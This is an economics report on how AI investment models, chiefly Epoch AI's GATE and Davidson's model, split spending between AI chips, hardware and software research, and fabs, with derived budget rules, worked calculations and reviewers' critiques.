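Potlogea and Ho explain this early spending by how much AI could earn. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would capture much of that. If more chips now would bring that AI sooner, the planner can justify spending an enormous amount. GATE also makes it expensive to expand the compute stock quickly, so starting early and building up gradually costs less than rushing.

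The argument depends on how soon automation arrives. Suppose full automation is ten years away and pay grows as fast as consumption. At the planner's required return, a year's pay for all the world's workers at that point is worth about $26 trillion today if growth is 3 percent a year, and about $19 trillion if it is 10 percent (own calculation). Even if AI captured all of that pay and cost nothing to run, bringing automation forward by one year would only roughly cover a single year's budget of $25 trillion. The planner in GATE spends so much partly because the rewards begin sooner than in this example. In the default simulation, the world economy grows by 23 percent in 2027, and growth can exceed 20 percent a year when AI can do only 30 percent of tasks.

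Potlogea and Ho consider growth of 23 percent in 2027 extremely unlikely, and they cannot fully explain why the planner invests so much more than real companies do. The possible reasons they mention are future regulation, the cost of robots for physical tasks, and something that investors can see but the model leaves out. Even when they made the planner undervalue research and doubt how far automation would go, the first year's AI investment was about 15 percent of GWP. They still think the results are some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence seems weak, because the planner invests so much in 2025 in order to get the growth that they consider extremely unlikely.

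In their podcast episode about GATE, *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* (2025), the economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin put the chance of such growth at about one in a thousand. When they narrowed the range of training compute over which automation happens in the online version, the jump in growth came a year later, in 2028. When they chose the most pessimistic settings available, the simulated world economy still grew by 10 percent in 2030. Benzell objects that a model like this should at least allow for a future without a takeoff. Epoch AI tells users that the results depend on the assumptions they enter and are not its forecasts.

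Potlogea and Ho give only the total, so it is unclear how much of the $25 trillion goes into hardware research. When they made the planner count only a tenth of each research dollar, the first-year total barely changed. This is weak evidence that most of the money buys compute, because with λ at 0.14, that adjustment would cut the best research budget by only about 30 percent (own calculation, assuming that better chips and software stay equally valuable).

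### If hardware research stopped working

If hardware research permanently stopped raising H in 2034, the research budget in Davidson's model would still follow its path. With wake-up in 2034, it would grow from $146 billion that year to $673 billion in 2043, and the world would spend about $3.1 trillion over those nine years without any improvement in chips (own calculation).

In GATE, the planner would cut the hardware research budget to zero, because a dollar of research would add nothing to future consumption, while spending it on consumption or chips would raise welfare. Total spending on AI might still fall, because computing power would stay expensive forever, which makes automation less attractive. Pushing the other way, the planner would no longer gain by waiting for better chips.

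If research yielded only a little, the planner would still fund a small program, because with λ below 1 the first dollars of research achieve far more than later ones. If research became a tenth as productive, the best budget would fall to about 7 percent of its former size (own calculation, holding the value of a better chip fixed). A similar decline happens gradually in GATE as H approaches its ceiling.

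The planner can do this only because the returns to research are known in advance. The computer solves all 160 years at once, and the equations include the physical ceiling on H, so the planner can prepare for the end of progress decades ahead. The planner faces no uncertainty in the basic version of GATE. Epoch AI offers an optional version in which the planner is unsure how much of the economy AI can automate and learns as AI improves, but still knows what research will yield. If hardware research failed unexpectedly, spending on it would continue as originally planned, much as it would on Davidson's path, until somebody changed the settings and ran the search again.

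### What the reviewers thought

The economist Ben Golub reviewed the model for Epoch AI and recommended publication in an economics journal. He especially liked that GATE distinguishes hardware progress, which helps only new chips, from software progress. He considered this distinction essential for a model of investment and had not seen it in earlier work. He noted that, apart from the side effects of research, competitive markets would make the same choices as the planner if they were complete enough. The planner's choices can therefore serve as a benchmark, and Golub wanted Epoch AI to study how taxes, subsidies and other distortions would move the world away from them.

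Golub mainly criticizes GATE for using a single fixed number to represent how well tasks can substitute for one another. He expects the relationship between people and AI to change as AI improves. For example, AI that helps experienced professionals with routine work today might supervise or replace them later. Potlogea and Ho tried much lower values of this number and still usually found rapid growth. That doesn't fully answer Golub, because the number stays constant within each of their simulations.

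Greenblatt had the opposite worry. He thought Epoch AI's assumptions amounted to ignoring AI that works much faster or better than people, and he called them "fatal". He wanted to know how AI would speed up research as it improved, and whether it could change how quickly companies build fabs. In Davidson's model, buying chips also speeds up the design of better ones, but in GATE more chips help research only indirectly, by making the world richer. If Greenblatt is right, the planner undervalues chips when dividing its spending. Users can raise λ to make research spending more productive, but the increase applies from the first year, before AI could have contributed much.

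Benzell and Fradkin questioned the planner assumption. Benzell pointed out that several leading companies each train similar systems, while the planner trains each system only once. He would divide the training compute by five, though he granted this might delay progress by only about a year. He also thought people might save much less if they expected AI to make them rich, which would leave less money for chips and research. The planner does allow for this through η, but he suspected the effect would be stronger in reality. He still thought GATE modelled training and running AI more carefully than any other economics paper he had seen.

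### Optimizing models after GATE

In 2025 Epoch AI listed additions it wanted to make to GATE, including a version in which companies and households trade in markets instead of following a planner. Economists could compare the wages and interest rates from this version with real ones, and see whether its companies divide their money between chips and research as the planner does.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) examines whether AI could keep speeding up its own progress if the number of human researchers and the amount of training compute stayed the same. It multiplies the strengths of the links in each feedback loop, such as the link from better algorithms to more capable AI and the link from more capable AI back to better algorithms. If the loops together have a strength above 1, progress accelerates by itself. Unlike GATE, the paper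 does not have a planner divide a budget among chips, hardware research and software research.

GATE's hardware equation falls just short of that condition. With φ at 0.0769 and a constant research budget, a 1 percent rise in H raises the yearly gain in H by about 0.92 percent, ignoring physical limits (own calculation). Better chips alone therefore do not accelerate chip progress, and the planner has to keep raising the research budget to keep H growing at the same rate.

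Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if a one-point rise on an index of AI capabilities made AI research at least 15 percent more productive. Their rough estimate of the actual gain since the arrival of coding agents is 9 percent, and they think the gain is rising. They also describe an extension in which higher output pays for more compute, as in GATE. But the condition they test is about acceleration, so it does not determine whether the next dollar should go to a chip designer or a data center.

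## Better chips later or more chips now

GATE divides money between chips and hardware research by adjusting 800 numbers at once, so users see the split but not the reasons for it. A few simplifications reduce the choice to a formula that can be worked out by hand. The formula treats an extra dollar of research as an investment and compares its cost with the money it saves on chips in later years.

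### What a research dollar saves

Epoch AI's starting budgets are $100 billion a year for hardware research and $200 billion for chips, with H growing by 27.5 percent a year. If the planner adds $1 billion, or 1 percent, to hardware research for one year, H's growth rate rises by 0.14 percent of its usual value, because λ is 0.14. H then ends the year about 0.0385 percent higher than otherwise (own calculation). In general, one more dollar of research raises H by the fraction λg divided by research spending, where g is the growth rate of H.

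The gain is tiny, but it applies to every chip bought afterwards. If chips are 1 percent better, the planner can get the same computing for about 1 percent less money, so a gain of 0.0385 percent saves $77 million a year on a chip budget of $200 billion (own calculation). The planner could instead spend the full $200 billion and get more computing. Near the best plan, the gain is worth about the same either way, because the last dollar spent on chips is worth about a dollar.

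Chip wear doesn't reduce the saving, since the chips that replace broken ones are better too. Adjustment costs, the extra cost of expanding the compute stock quickly, don't reduce it either, because *GATE* includes them in the total cost of chips, which it divides by H.

The saving fades over time because researchers who start from better chips find the next improvement harder, so they lose part of their head start every year. Fishing out removes φg, or about 2.1 percent of the head start a year. The physical ceiling removes another 2.4 percent, because a higher H leaves less room for progress. GATE measures that room as the natural logarithm of the ratio between the ceiling and the current H. At the start this ratio is 10^5 and its logarithm is about 11.5, so the ceiling removes g/11.5 of the head start a year. At the combined rate of 4.5 percent a year, half of the head start is gone after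 about 15 years (own calculations).

If chip spending stays flat, the extra $1 billion of research eventually saves about $1.7 billion, half of it more than 15 years from now. A planner who discounts future money at 5 percent a year values those savings at $810 million today (own calculations). At Epoch AI's starting budgets, the planner would therefore do slightly better to spend the $1 billion on chips.

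### The rule

Hardware research has the right budget when its last dollar saves exactly one dollar, valued today. Adding up the yearly savings and setting the total equal to one gives this rule (own derivation from GATE's equations):

hardware research ÷ chip spending = λg / (r + φg + g/ln(Hmax/H0) − n)

Here r is the discount rate on money (the yearly return the planner requires), n is the yearly growth rate of chip spending, and Hmax/H0 is the ratio of H's ceiling to its current value. The numerator measures how strongly research spending raises H, and the denominator measures how quickly the savings lose value. Discounting and fading reduce that value, while growth in chip spending increases it because the same percentage saving applies to a bigger bill.

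With GATE's defaults and g at 27.5 percent, the numerator is 0.0385 and the denominator is 0.045 + r − n. The figures in this table were calculated for this report.

| Discount rate (r) | Growth of chip spending (n) | Research per dollar of chips | Research to match $200 billion of chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | $0.41 | $81 billion |
| 9.4% | 3% | $0.35 | $71 billion |
| 34% | 0% | $0.10 | $20 billion |
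| 34% | 20% | $0.21 | $42 billion |
| 34% | 30% | $0.45 | $91 billion |

At a discount rate of 34 percent, the planner should spend four and a half times as much on research when chip spending grows by 30 percent a year as when it stays flat. How much hardware research the world needs therefore depends largely on how many chips people will buy in ten or twenty years.

The rule holds only if chip spending grows at a steady rate and the denominator is positive. With r at 5 percent and n at 30 percent, the denominator is negative. The savings would then grow faster than the planner discounts them, so their discounted total would be infinite and no research budget would be large enough. Chip spending cannot outgrow the economy forever, so the rule doesn't apply to such a boom. The answer is finite if the boom ends. If chip spending grows by 30 percent a year for ten years and by 3 percent a year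 afterwards, the best ratio is about 0.31 with r at 34 percent throughout. If r falls to 9.4 percent when the boom ends, the ratio is about 0.41 (own calculations).

The rule also fails when chip spending jumps suddenly. GATE's planner raises total AI spending about 80-fold in the first year, and research done just before such a jump is worth far more than an estimate based on the current chip budget. If chip spending were about to rise from $200 billion to $2 trillion, the extra $1 billion of research would save $770 million in its first year instead of $77 million (own calculation).

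The best ratio also changes as H rises. If the research budget stays at $100 billion, H takes about 26 years to rise a hundredfold. By then H is growing by only 11.6 percent a year, and with r at 5 percent and flat chip spending, the best ratio has fallen from 0.41 to 0.21. The assumed ceiling matters less at the start, when Epoch AI's lowest ceiling gives a ratio of 0.35 and its highest gives 0.44 (own calculations). Most of the uncertainty is about λ, because the ratio is proportional to it if everything else stays the same.

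### Why fast growth raises the discount rate

The planner discounts future money more heavily when people are about to become rich, because an extra dollar adds less to the welfare of richer people. If consumption per person grows by 20 percent a year and η has its default value of 1.45, an extra dollar next year is worth about 71 cents today (own calculation), so the required return is 34 percent.

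A high discount rate reduces the value of research spending much more than that of chip purchases. A chip does most of its work within three or four years, but if chip spending stays flat, about 80 percent of the savings from a dollar of research arrive more than five years later. At a 34 percent discount rate, a dollar that arrives in five years is worth 18 cents today (own calculations).

Fast growth also makes chip spending grow faster, which raises the best ratio and works against the effect of a higher r. If chip spending stays a constant share of output, n rises along with consumption growth. When growth rises from 3 to 20 percent, r rises by about 25 percentage points and n by 17, so the best ratio falls from 0.35 to 0.21. If n were held at zero, the ratio would fall to 0.10. The two effects would cancel exactly if η were 1. With η at 1.7, the average for the United States in the survey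 of published estimates that Epoch AI started from, the ratio at 20 percent growth would be about 0.16 (own calculations). So η affects hardware research mainly when the world economy is growing very fast.

### Older formulas for the best research budget

Economists worked out a similar trade-off for research in general in the 1990s. The usual starting point is *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth* (Jones, 1995). In its model, companies choose how much research to do, but the economy's long-run growth rate depends on things like population growth. A bigger research budget makes the economy richer but doesn't permanently raise its growth rate.

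GATE's hardware equation has the same property if there is no ceiling. H eventually grows λ/φ times as fast as research spending, or about 1.8 times as fast with the default values. Hardware research spending would have to rise by about 15 percent a year to keep H growing by 27.5 percent a year (own calculation). The table rows with flat chip spending therefore give the right split only at one moment, because research spending in a constant ratio to a flat chip budget is also flat and cannot hold g at 27.5 percent.

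*Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (Jones and Williams, 1997) defines the social rate of return to research with a thought experiment. People give up one unit of consumption today and spend it on research. The next year they cut research by just enough to return the stock of ideas to its old path, and they consume everything they have gained. That gain is the social rate of return. It consists of extra output from the new ideas, a change in how productive later research is, and a gain or loss from the changing cost of producing ideas.

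With chips in place of output, the yearly return on hardware research is λg × (chip spending ÷ research spending), minus the fading rate, plus n, the growth rate of chip spending. At Epoch AI's starting budgets, that is 7.7 percent minus 4.5 percent plus n. The return is therefore 3.2 percent if chip spending stays flat and 33.2 percent if it grows by 30 percent a year (own calculations). The planner requires 5 percent in the first case and 34 percent in the second, so the return is slightly too low in both. Most of the 33.2 percent comes from growth in chip spending, because the same percentage gain in H saves more money when next year's spending is larger.

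Research spending is at its best level when this return equals r. For the whole economy, Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, derived a formula that becomes this in GATE's notation:

research ÷ output = λσg / (r + φg − n)

Here g is the growth rate of the stock of ideas, n is the growth rate of output, and σ (sigma) is the percentage by which output rises when the stock of ideas grows by 1 percent. The rule for chips has the same form, but it replaces output with chip spending and sets σ to 1, since a 1 percent gain in H cuts the chip bill by 1 percent. It also adds a term for the physical ceiling, which the 1999 formula doesn't have. The agreement between the two is some reassurance that the derivation is right, but it isn't evidence that GATE's values for λ and φ are correct.

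In the 1999 paper, the best research share of output depends strongly on λ. With a discount rate of 7 percent, it is 6.5 percent when λ is 0.25 and 17 percent when λ is 1. Putting GATE's λ of 0.14 into the same formula gives about 4 percent (own calculation). Jones and Williams considered 0.5 a plausible lower bound for λ. Their figure describes research across the whole private economy, while Epoch AI's 0.14 allows for money that only raises researchers' pay.

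Jones and Williams concluded in 1997 that the best research budget was more than four times actual spending. They divided an estimated return of about 28 to 30 percent by a 7 percent discount rate, the average real return on the American stock market over a century. The published version, *Measuring the Social Return to R&D* (1998), put the best budget at two to four times actual spending or more.

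Their conclusion depends on slow growth. If people required a return of 34 percent, the same division would give about 0.8 to 0.9, and the evidence would no longer show that the world spends too little on research (own calculation). Estimates of the social returns to research are typically large across a variety of methods, according to *A Calculation of the Social Returns to Innovation*. But Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports that there is still little consensus on how large the returns are. These economy-wide estimates don't show how much a particular industry, such as chipmaking, should spend.

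### Two ways to spend $100 billion

The rule compares single dollars, but a planner who expects AI to transform the economy might add much more. Suppose the planner has an extra $100 billion a year, again starting from $100 billion of research and $200 billion of chips. If it all goes to chips, the world buys 1.5 times as much computing capacity every year from the start, ignoring adjustment costs. If it all goes to research, chip spending stays at $200 billion and the growth rate of H rises from 27.5 to about 30.3 percent.

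In the research plan, yearly purchases of computing capacity start a third lower but grow 2.8 percentage points a year faster, so they catch up after a little over 14 years. The compute stock takes about 16 years to catch up because it still includes older chips from the years when the research plan bought less (own calculations, assuming constant growth rates). Whether 14 years is too long depends on the discount rate, r. A dollar of benefit 14 years from now is worth about 50 cents today if r is 5 percent, and less than a cent if r is 34 percent.

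Growth rates would not stay constant, which makes the research plan look worse. If budgets do not change after the first increase, fishing out alone delays the catch-up to about 21 years, and with the physical ceiling as well, the research plan never catches up. Its advantage in H peaks at about 39 percent after some 50 years, short of the 50 percent it needs, then shrinks as both plans approach the same ceiling (own calculations).

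Large research programs can still be worthwhile on GATE's defaults. The extra $100 billion buys proportionally so many chips only because the chip budget is small. If the world already spent $2 trillion a year on chips, another $100 billion would raise purchases by 5 percent, and doubling the research budget would catch up with that increase in less than two years (own calculation). Research costs the same however many chips people buy afterwards, so it becomes a better investment as the chip budget grows. Davidson's example of somebody who plans to spend $1 trillion on a training run relies on the same logic.

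### Hardware gains wait for new chips

Better software improves the whole installed stock at once, but a gain in H spreads only as new chips replace and outnumber old ones. If chip spending is flat and H grows by 27.5 percent a year, a 1 percent gain in H raises total computing capacity by 0.44 percent after one year, 0.68 percent after two and 0.90 percent after four. On average the gain takes about 1.7 years to arrive. If chips never wore out, the average delay would be 3.6 years, so the high rate of wear roughly halves software's advantage in speed. If chip spending rises by 30 percent a year, the delay falls from 1.7 years to about 1.1 (own calculations).

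The rule for software research is the same as for hardware research, except that an extra factor for this head start makes software research worth more by (r − n) times the average delay. With r at 34 percent and flat chip spending, a software gain is worth 59 percent more than a hardware gain of the same size and duration, or 124 percent more without any wear. With wear and r at 5 percent, the advantage is about 9 percent (own calculations).

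On GATE's defaults, a head start in software also shrinks much faster than one in hardware, by about 30 percent a year compared with 4.5 percent. This is because software efficiency starts out growing by 70 percent a year, with a fishing-out exponent of 0.32 and a ceiling of 10,000 times the starting level. The table compares the best budgets for the two kinds of research (own calculations, using starting growth rates).

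| Discount rate and growth of chip spending | Hardware research per dollar of chips | Software research per dollar of chips |
|---|---|---|
| r = 5%, n = 0% | $0.41 | $0.30 |
| r = 34%, n = 0% | $0.10 | $0.24 |
| r = 34%, n = 30% | $0.45 | $0.30 |

The best budget for software research changes little from one case to the next, because software research pays off soon and discounting reduces its benefit only slightly. Hardware research pays off over decades, so its best budget varies more with r and n. With flat chip spending and a 34 percent discount rate, the planner should spend more than twice as much on software research as on hardware research.

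For a chip budget of $200 billion, the best software budget is between $49 billion and $61 billion a year. Epoch AI's starting figure is only $5 billion. Even if the true figure were several times higher, GATE's planner would still expand software research first, and proportionally much more than anything else. One reason for caution is that software research in GATE takes only money, while real researchers also need chips for their experiments. If good ideas need a lot of computing power to test, part of the software budget would have to buy chips.

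### The case for waiting

Besides spending on research or chips now, the planner can save the money and buy better chips later. In *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations* (1999), Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, astronomers at the University of Arizona, worked out when waiting makes sense for a large calculation. They assumed that the computing power available at a given price doubles every 18 months, so a buyer with a fixed budget can start now on a slow machine or wait and start on a faster one.

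A calculation that would take about 41 months on today's machine finishes soonest if the buyer waits a year. The newer machine takes 26 months, so the result arrives about three months sooner than if the work had started immediately. Waiting never helps if the job would take less than 26 months on today's machine. This cutoff is the time in which computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 2.7, which equals one divided by the growth rate.

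At GATE's 27.5 percent a year, the cutoff is about 3.6 years. A calculation that would take ten years on today's chips should start about 3.7 years from now and would finish about 7.3 years from now (own calculations). AI companies normally finish training runs in months, well below the cutoff, so this argument gives them no reason to wait.

*Simulations* (2012), a paper on the pitfalls of computer simulation, repeats the calculation and similarly concludes that it is not useful to buy a computer for a calculation that will take several years. This assumes that the owner never upgrades the machine, which the paper acknowledges is somewhat unrealistic. The paper also warns that Moore's law, the steady growth in computing power that both calculations rely on, is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

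A planner has a much stronger reason to wait if the chips would have nothing useful to do for years. Only about 5 percent of chips bought today will still work in ten years, when a dollar will buy nearly 16 times as much computing. A buyer who will not use the chips until then would get over 300 times as much capacity per dollar by waiting (own calculation). No reasonable estimate of AI's future value could justify stockpiling chips.

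If a chip can be used immediately, an owner who buys it now instead of a year from now gives up the return r on the money, loses some of the chip to wear and misses the fall in price. With r at 5 percent, these costs total 62.5 percent of the price a year, or about $25,000 for a $40,000 H100. With r at 34 percent, they total about $36,600 (own calculations). Waiting is better only if the chip would earn less than these costs over the year.

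Better research raises the amount a chip must earn to be worth buying now. For example, if doubling the research budget raises the growth rate of H to 30.3 percent, an H100 has to earn about $1,100 more a year (own calculation). Part of the benefit of research therefore comes from postponing purchases. GATE's planner accounts for this because the model solves for all years together.

Early chips can also contribute to later systems. GATE adds each year's training compute to a running total, so training in 2026 still counts towards the largest system in 2030. But according to *GATE*, when training budgets grow exponentially, the most recent additions make up most of the total, so early training adds relatively little. A stronger reason to buy early is that AI can take over some tasks in the meantime, and the extra output then pays for more chips and research.

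Waiting also makes sense only if chips will improve whether or not anyone buys the current ones. A single astronomer can safely assume this, but if every buyer waited, Nvidia and TSMC would lose much of the revenue that pays for their research, and the better chips would arrive late or not at all. GATE avoids this problem because its planner can pay for research directly, without revenue from chip sales. The planner still cannot wait and then buy everything at once, because adjustment costs make a sudden expansion far more expensive than a gradual one.

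## Where chip factories enter the models

Neither *GATE* nor Davidson's model has a budget for fabs. *GATE* treats chips, fabs and data centers as a single kind of investment, which adds FLOP per year to the compute stock. The planner therefore never decides to build a fab, and the model doesn't track how many fabs exist or how busy they are. If fabs can't keep up with demand, compute becomes more expensive.

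### Paying extra for speed

The extra expense is an adjustment cost, which rises with the speed at which the planner expands the compute stock:

total cost = Q ÷ (χ × a × H) × [(1 + a × new compute ÷ Q)^χ − 1]

New compute is the FLOP per year that the planner adds. The exponent χ (chi) sets how steeply the cost rises, and the timescale a sets how soon it starts to rise. Epoch AI's defaults are 4 for χ and two years for a. Without adjustment costs, the planner would pay only new compute ÷ H, which is the base price. Dividing the total cost by the base price gives a simpler formula:

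cost multiple = [(1 + a × x)^χ − 1] ÷ (χ × a × x)

Here x is a year's purchases as a share of the existing stock. If x is 30 percent, a × x is 0.6, and (1.6⁴ − 1) / 2.4 is about 2.3, so each unit costs about 2.3 times the base price on average. Since 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, a planner who only replaces worn-out chips already pays this much.

The table shows how quickly the cost grows (own calculations). The mildest and steepest columns use the ends of Epoch AI's ranges, which are 3 to 5 for χ and one to four years for a.

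| Year's purchases as a share of the stock | Average cost, default | Cost of the last unit, default | Average cost, mildest settings | Average cost, steepest settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 × base price | 4.1 × | 1.3 × | 8.4 × |
| 100% | 10 × | 27 × | 2.3 × | 156 × |
| 300% | 100 × | 343 × | 7 × | about 6,200 × |

Epoch AI assumed the exponent rather than estimating it from data on chips. It uses an exponent of 2 for ordinary capital and assumes much steeper costs for compute, because AI chips depend on a supply chain that is hard to expand. An example in Epoch AI's documentation seems to contain an error. The example has an exponent of 2, a timescale of one year and investment equal to 100 percent of the stock, and it puts the loss to adjustment costs at around 70 percent of the money invested. The formula gives a loss of 27 percent, so 70 percent is roughly the share that remains.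 With the default settings, the loss would be 63 percent (own calculations).

The cost also depends on how much compute the simulation starts with. Epoch AI's default is 10^28 FLOP per year for running AI. If that is the whole stock, the starting budget of $200 billion buys 128 percent of it in a year, at nearly 16 times the base price. Epoch AI also cites an estimate that the world's AI chips could deliver up to 3 × 10^29 FLOP per year. With that stock, the same budget would only just replace the chips that wear out, at 2.3 times the base price. In either case, if the planner spent all of its first-year $25 trillion on compute, 125 times the money would buy only four to seven times as much (own calculations).

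The default curve looks too steep compared with recent experience. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) roughly estimates that the stock of AI chips doubles about once a year, because Nvidia's AI chip revenue does. If 30 percent of the stock wears out each year, purchases run at a yearly rate of about 100 percent of the current stock. At that rate, GATE's formula would put the price of an H100 at about $400,000 (own calculation), roughly ten times what buyers paid.

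One explanation is that the $40,000 price already includes the extra cost of rapid expansion, which GATE would then count twice. This is probably the case, because Epoch AI took the price from a 2023 news story about H100s selling on eBay, where resellers can charge more when chips are scarce. If so, the base price should be nearer $4,000, and H should start at 10^19 instead of 10^18, which is the top of Epoch AI's range.

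### How long a fab takes

Epoch AI based the two-year timescale on 635 fab projects in VerWey's *No Permits, No Fabs* (2021). The projects took an average of 682 days from the start of construction to the start of production, ranging from 584 days in Japan to 781 in Southeast Asia.

These figures leave out planning and permits, as well as the expansions of existing fabs that Samsung and TSMC often carry out. VerWey puts the typical time to build a fab at two to four years. In the United States, the average rose from 665 days in the 1990s to 918 in the 2010s, while in China it fell from 747 in the 2000s to 675 in the 2010s. China had 95 new fab projects in the 2010s, compared with 22 in the United States.

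Permits can add a lot to the time it takes to build a fab. CSIS's *Streamlining the Permitting Process for Fab Construction* cites a 2017 report by the US president's science advisers, who found that permits for larger fabs can take 12 to 18 months. Exyte, a company that designs and builds fabs, estimates that building one takes about 19 months in Taiwan and 38 in the United States, according to Tom's Hardware's *Building a chipmaking fab in the US costs twice as much*. The gap is partly due to permits and partly due to American crews not building around the clock.

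If the timescale in GATE were 19 months, purchases of 100 percent of the stock would cost about 7 times the base price. At 38 months, they would cost about 24 times the base price (own calculations). So where companies build the next fabs substantially affects the planner's costs.

A construction time also probably does not belong in this formula. A fab that takes two years to build produces nothing in its first year, however much its owner pays, but in GATE enough money always buys compute in the current year. The formula would fit better if buyers could mostly get chips sooner by paying more, for example by outbidding the makers of phone chips for space in existing fabs. *GATE* itself names advanced chip manufacturing capacity as a limit that adjustment costs may not fully capture.

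### Better chips from the same fab

GATE measures expansion in FLOP, but a fab produces wafers, the silicon discs on which it prints many chips at once. Chipmakers state a fab's capacity as the number of wafers it can start each month. If Nvidia improves a design so that each wafer yields twice as much computing power, the fab does the same work as before, but GATE charges the planner as if the fab had doubled its output.

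Suppose a planner's budget in GATE buys new compute equal to 100 percent of the existing stock in a year, at ten times the base price. If H doubled overnight, the same budget would buy only 28 percent more compute, because the cost multiple would rise from 10 to almost 16. In a model that counted wafers, it would buy twice as much compute as before. If purchases started at 30 percent of the stock, the gain in GATE would be 44 percent (own calculations).

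The penalty shrinks as the compute stock grows, since the same purchases become a smaller share of it. But if H keeps improving, the penalty never disappears. If the world's fabs made the same number of AI chips every year, but each year's chips were 27.5 percent better, the compute stock would eventually also grow by 27.5 percent a year. Purchases would then settle at 57.5 percent of the stock, and each unit would cost 4.4 times the base price. If chips stopped improving, the multiple would be 2.3, even though the fabs would still make the same number of chips (own calculations).

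Whether GATE understates the value of hardware research depends on what the comparison holds constant. Suppose a planner needs a given amount of compute each year, and chips become 1 percent better at no extra cost. In GATE, this saves 1 percent of the chip bill. If the same formula counted chips instead of FLOP, the planner could skip the last and most expensive purchases. The first year's saving would then be 1.8 percent of the bill if purchases equal 30 percent of the chip stock, and 2.7 percent if they equal 100 percent. The advantage fades in later years, because a smaller chip stock implies less manufacturing capacity in the formula. With purchases at 30 percent of the stock, research is worth about 11 percent more than in GATE over the whole future at a discount rate of 5 percent, and 41 percent more at a rate of 34 percent (own calculations).

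GATE understates research for a given chip bill but overstates it for a given number of chips, because it also makes the bill larger. The fabs that never expand cost the planner almost twice as much in GATE as in a model that counts chips, and 1 percent of the larger bill is worth more than 1.4 percent of the smaller one. The comparison at a given chip bill is probably the better guide to real budgets, because people can observe chip spending but not the planner's imaginary costs. Only solving both versions would show which effect is larger in the planner's own plan.

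Some gains in H also require changes to fabs. A new chip design can often go straight into production, but a better machine from ASML has to be installed in a fab first, and some new types of chip need a new fab. For gains that require such changes, GATE's charge is closer to the truth.

### Capacity in Davidson's model

Davidson's 2023 model comes closer to counting wafers, because its 22 percent limit on growth applies only to the number of chips. If H doubles, the same purchases deliver twice as much compute, and the limit does not reduce that gain.

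Chip factories serve only as evidence for the 22 percent limit. Nobody in the simulation can pay to exceed that limit, whereas GATE allows any speed at a price.

In Davidson's model, chip purchases start growing faster as soon as investors wake up, before anyone could finish a new fab. This is plausible only if existing fabs switch to AI chips. On his figures, AI chips made up $20 billion of the industry's $550 billion revenue, so there was plenty of room to switch. If a tenth of the rest had switched, AI chip production would have more than tripled without any new fabs (own calculation). However, many fabs make older kinds of chips and can't produce anything like an H100. GATE can't represent such a switch. It compares purchases only with the existing stock of AI compute, so a threefold increase looks extremely expensive even when the fabs already exist.

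### What a chip's price already pays for

The price a cloud company pays for an H100 covers materials, wages, some of the wear on TSMC's fab, some of the research at Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, and profit for all of them. Davidson's figures for the whole chip industry give a rough idea of the proportions. The industry spends $70 billion on research, about 13 percent of its revenue, and $130 billion on capital, about 24 percent. On these averages, a $40,000 chip would include about $5,000 for research and $9,500 for fabs and equipment (own calculations). The profit on AI chips is probably much higher than the industry's average.

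In GATE, the planner then pays for hardware research separately. The starting research budget of $100 billion is based on the research spending of companies such as Intel, Nvidia and TSMC, which fund it largely from chip sales. If all of the $200 billion compute budget went on chips, about $25 billion of it would already be paying for research, so about a quarter of the research budget would be counted twice (own calculation). Any research the planner adds beyond the starting budget is not included in the price of today's chips, so it is not counted twice.

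The profit matters more for the split. A company that buys from Nvidia pays Nvidia's profit, but for a planner who runs the whole economy, profit only moves money between people and uses no labor or materials. If half of a chip's price were profit and research, a chip would cost the planner half its price, and making chips 1 percent better would save half as much. With a 5 percent discount rate and flat chip spending, the best research budget for the number of chips that $200 billion buys would fall from $81 billion to about $41 billion (own calculation). The planner would also buy more chips at the lower cost, which would push the research budget back up.

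Adding Davidson's ceilings can also count the same spending twice. Chips at 10 percent of GWP and hardware research at 3 percent add up to 13 percent, but if chip sales pay for the research, the total is closer to 10 percent.

### Designing chips and making them

Davidson later separated the two activities more clearly, though not in a model of budgets. In a 2025 paper on whether AI could set off an intelligence explosion, a period of very rapid progress in which AI improves AI, Davidson and colleagues distinguish better software, better chip technology and more chip production. Chip technology covers the thinking work at companies like Nvidia, TSMC and ASML that improves chips without adding factories. Chip production means building and running more factories, which AI could speed up only with robots that do the physical work.

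| | Chip technology | Chip production |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Months to fit new technology into fabs, then many months to print the chips | Years to build new fabs |
| Room to grow before physical limits | About a millionfold | About 100,000-fold with energy captured on Earth |
| Chance that AI could keep progress accelerating through this channel alone | About 65% | About 80% |

Davidson and colleagues call these numbers very rough. They think today's kind of chip can provide only about a hundredfold of the gain in chip technology.

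Their companion note, *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025), explains the percentages. For chip technology, it starts from Davidson's estimate that doubling all research inputs gives about five doublings of FLOP per dollar. Human thinking is perhaps 60 percent of those inputs, which lowers the figure to three. Better chips also make it possible to train more capable AI, which might raise it to six. Diminishing returns lower it to about four, and it falls further as chips approach physical limits, though probably not below one. For chip production, the note argues that twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories, and more than twice as many if robots also improve their own design. Scarce raw materials could weaken this effect.

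The five doublings of FLOP per dollar combine gains in energy efficiency with chips that are cheaper to make and run. Only some of these gains would get more computing power out of the same wafers. The boundary between chip technology and chip production is also blurred, because Davidson and colleagues count better manufacturing processes as chip technology, and these processes let the same fab make more chips.

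They argue that anyone trying to speed up AI would start where delays are shortest, with software first, then chip designs that don't require changes to fabs, and fabs last. This is a reasonable guess about the order in which results appear, but a poor rule for spending money, because a fab that has to open in 2029 needs money in 2027 or earlier. A planner who expects to run out of better designs should therefore start building fabs well before that happens.

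They also expect the delays to shrink as AI improves, for example because it finds faster ways to build fabs, but GATE keeps its two-year timescale for the whole simulation. Greenblatt raised this in his review and suggested that very advanced AI might bypass the existing chip supply chain, perhaps with nanotechnology.

### If fabs had their own budget

Some of the numbers needed for a model with a separate fab stock already exist. Davidson puts the chip industry's capital spending at $130 billion, almost twice what the industry spends on research. VerWey reports that buildings account for 20 to 40 percent of the capital cost of a new fab, so most of the money goes on equipment. VerWey also expected about $39 billion of American subsidies to go towards new manufacturing capacity, about 30 percent of the industry's annual capital spending (own calculation).

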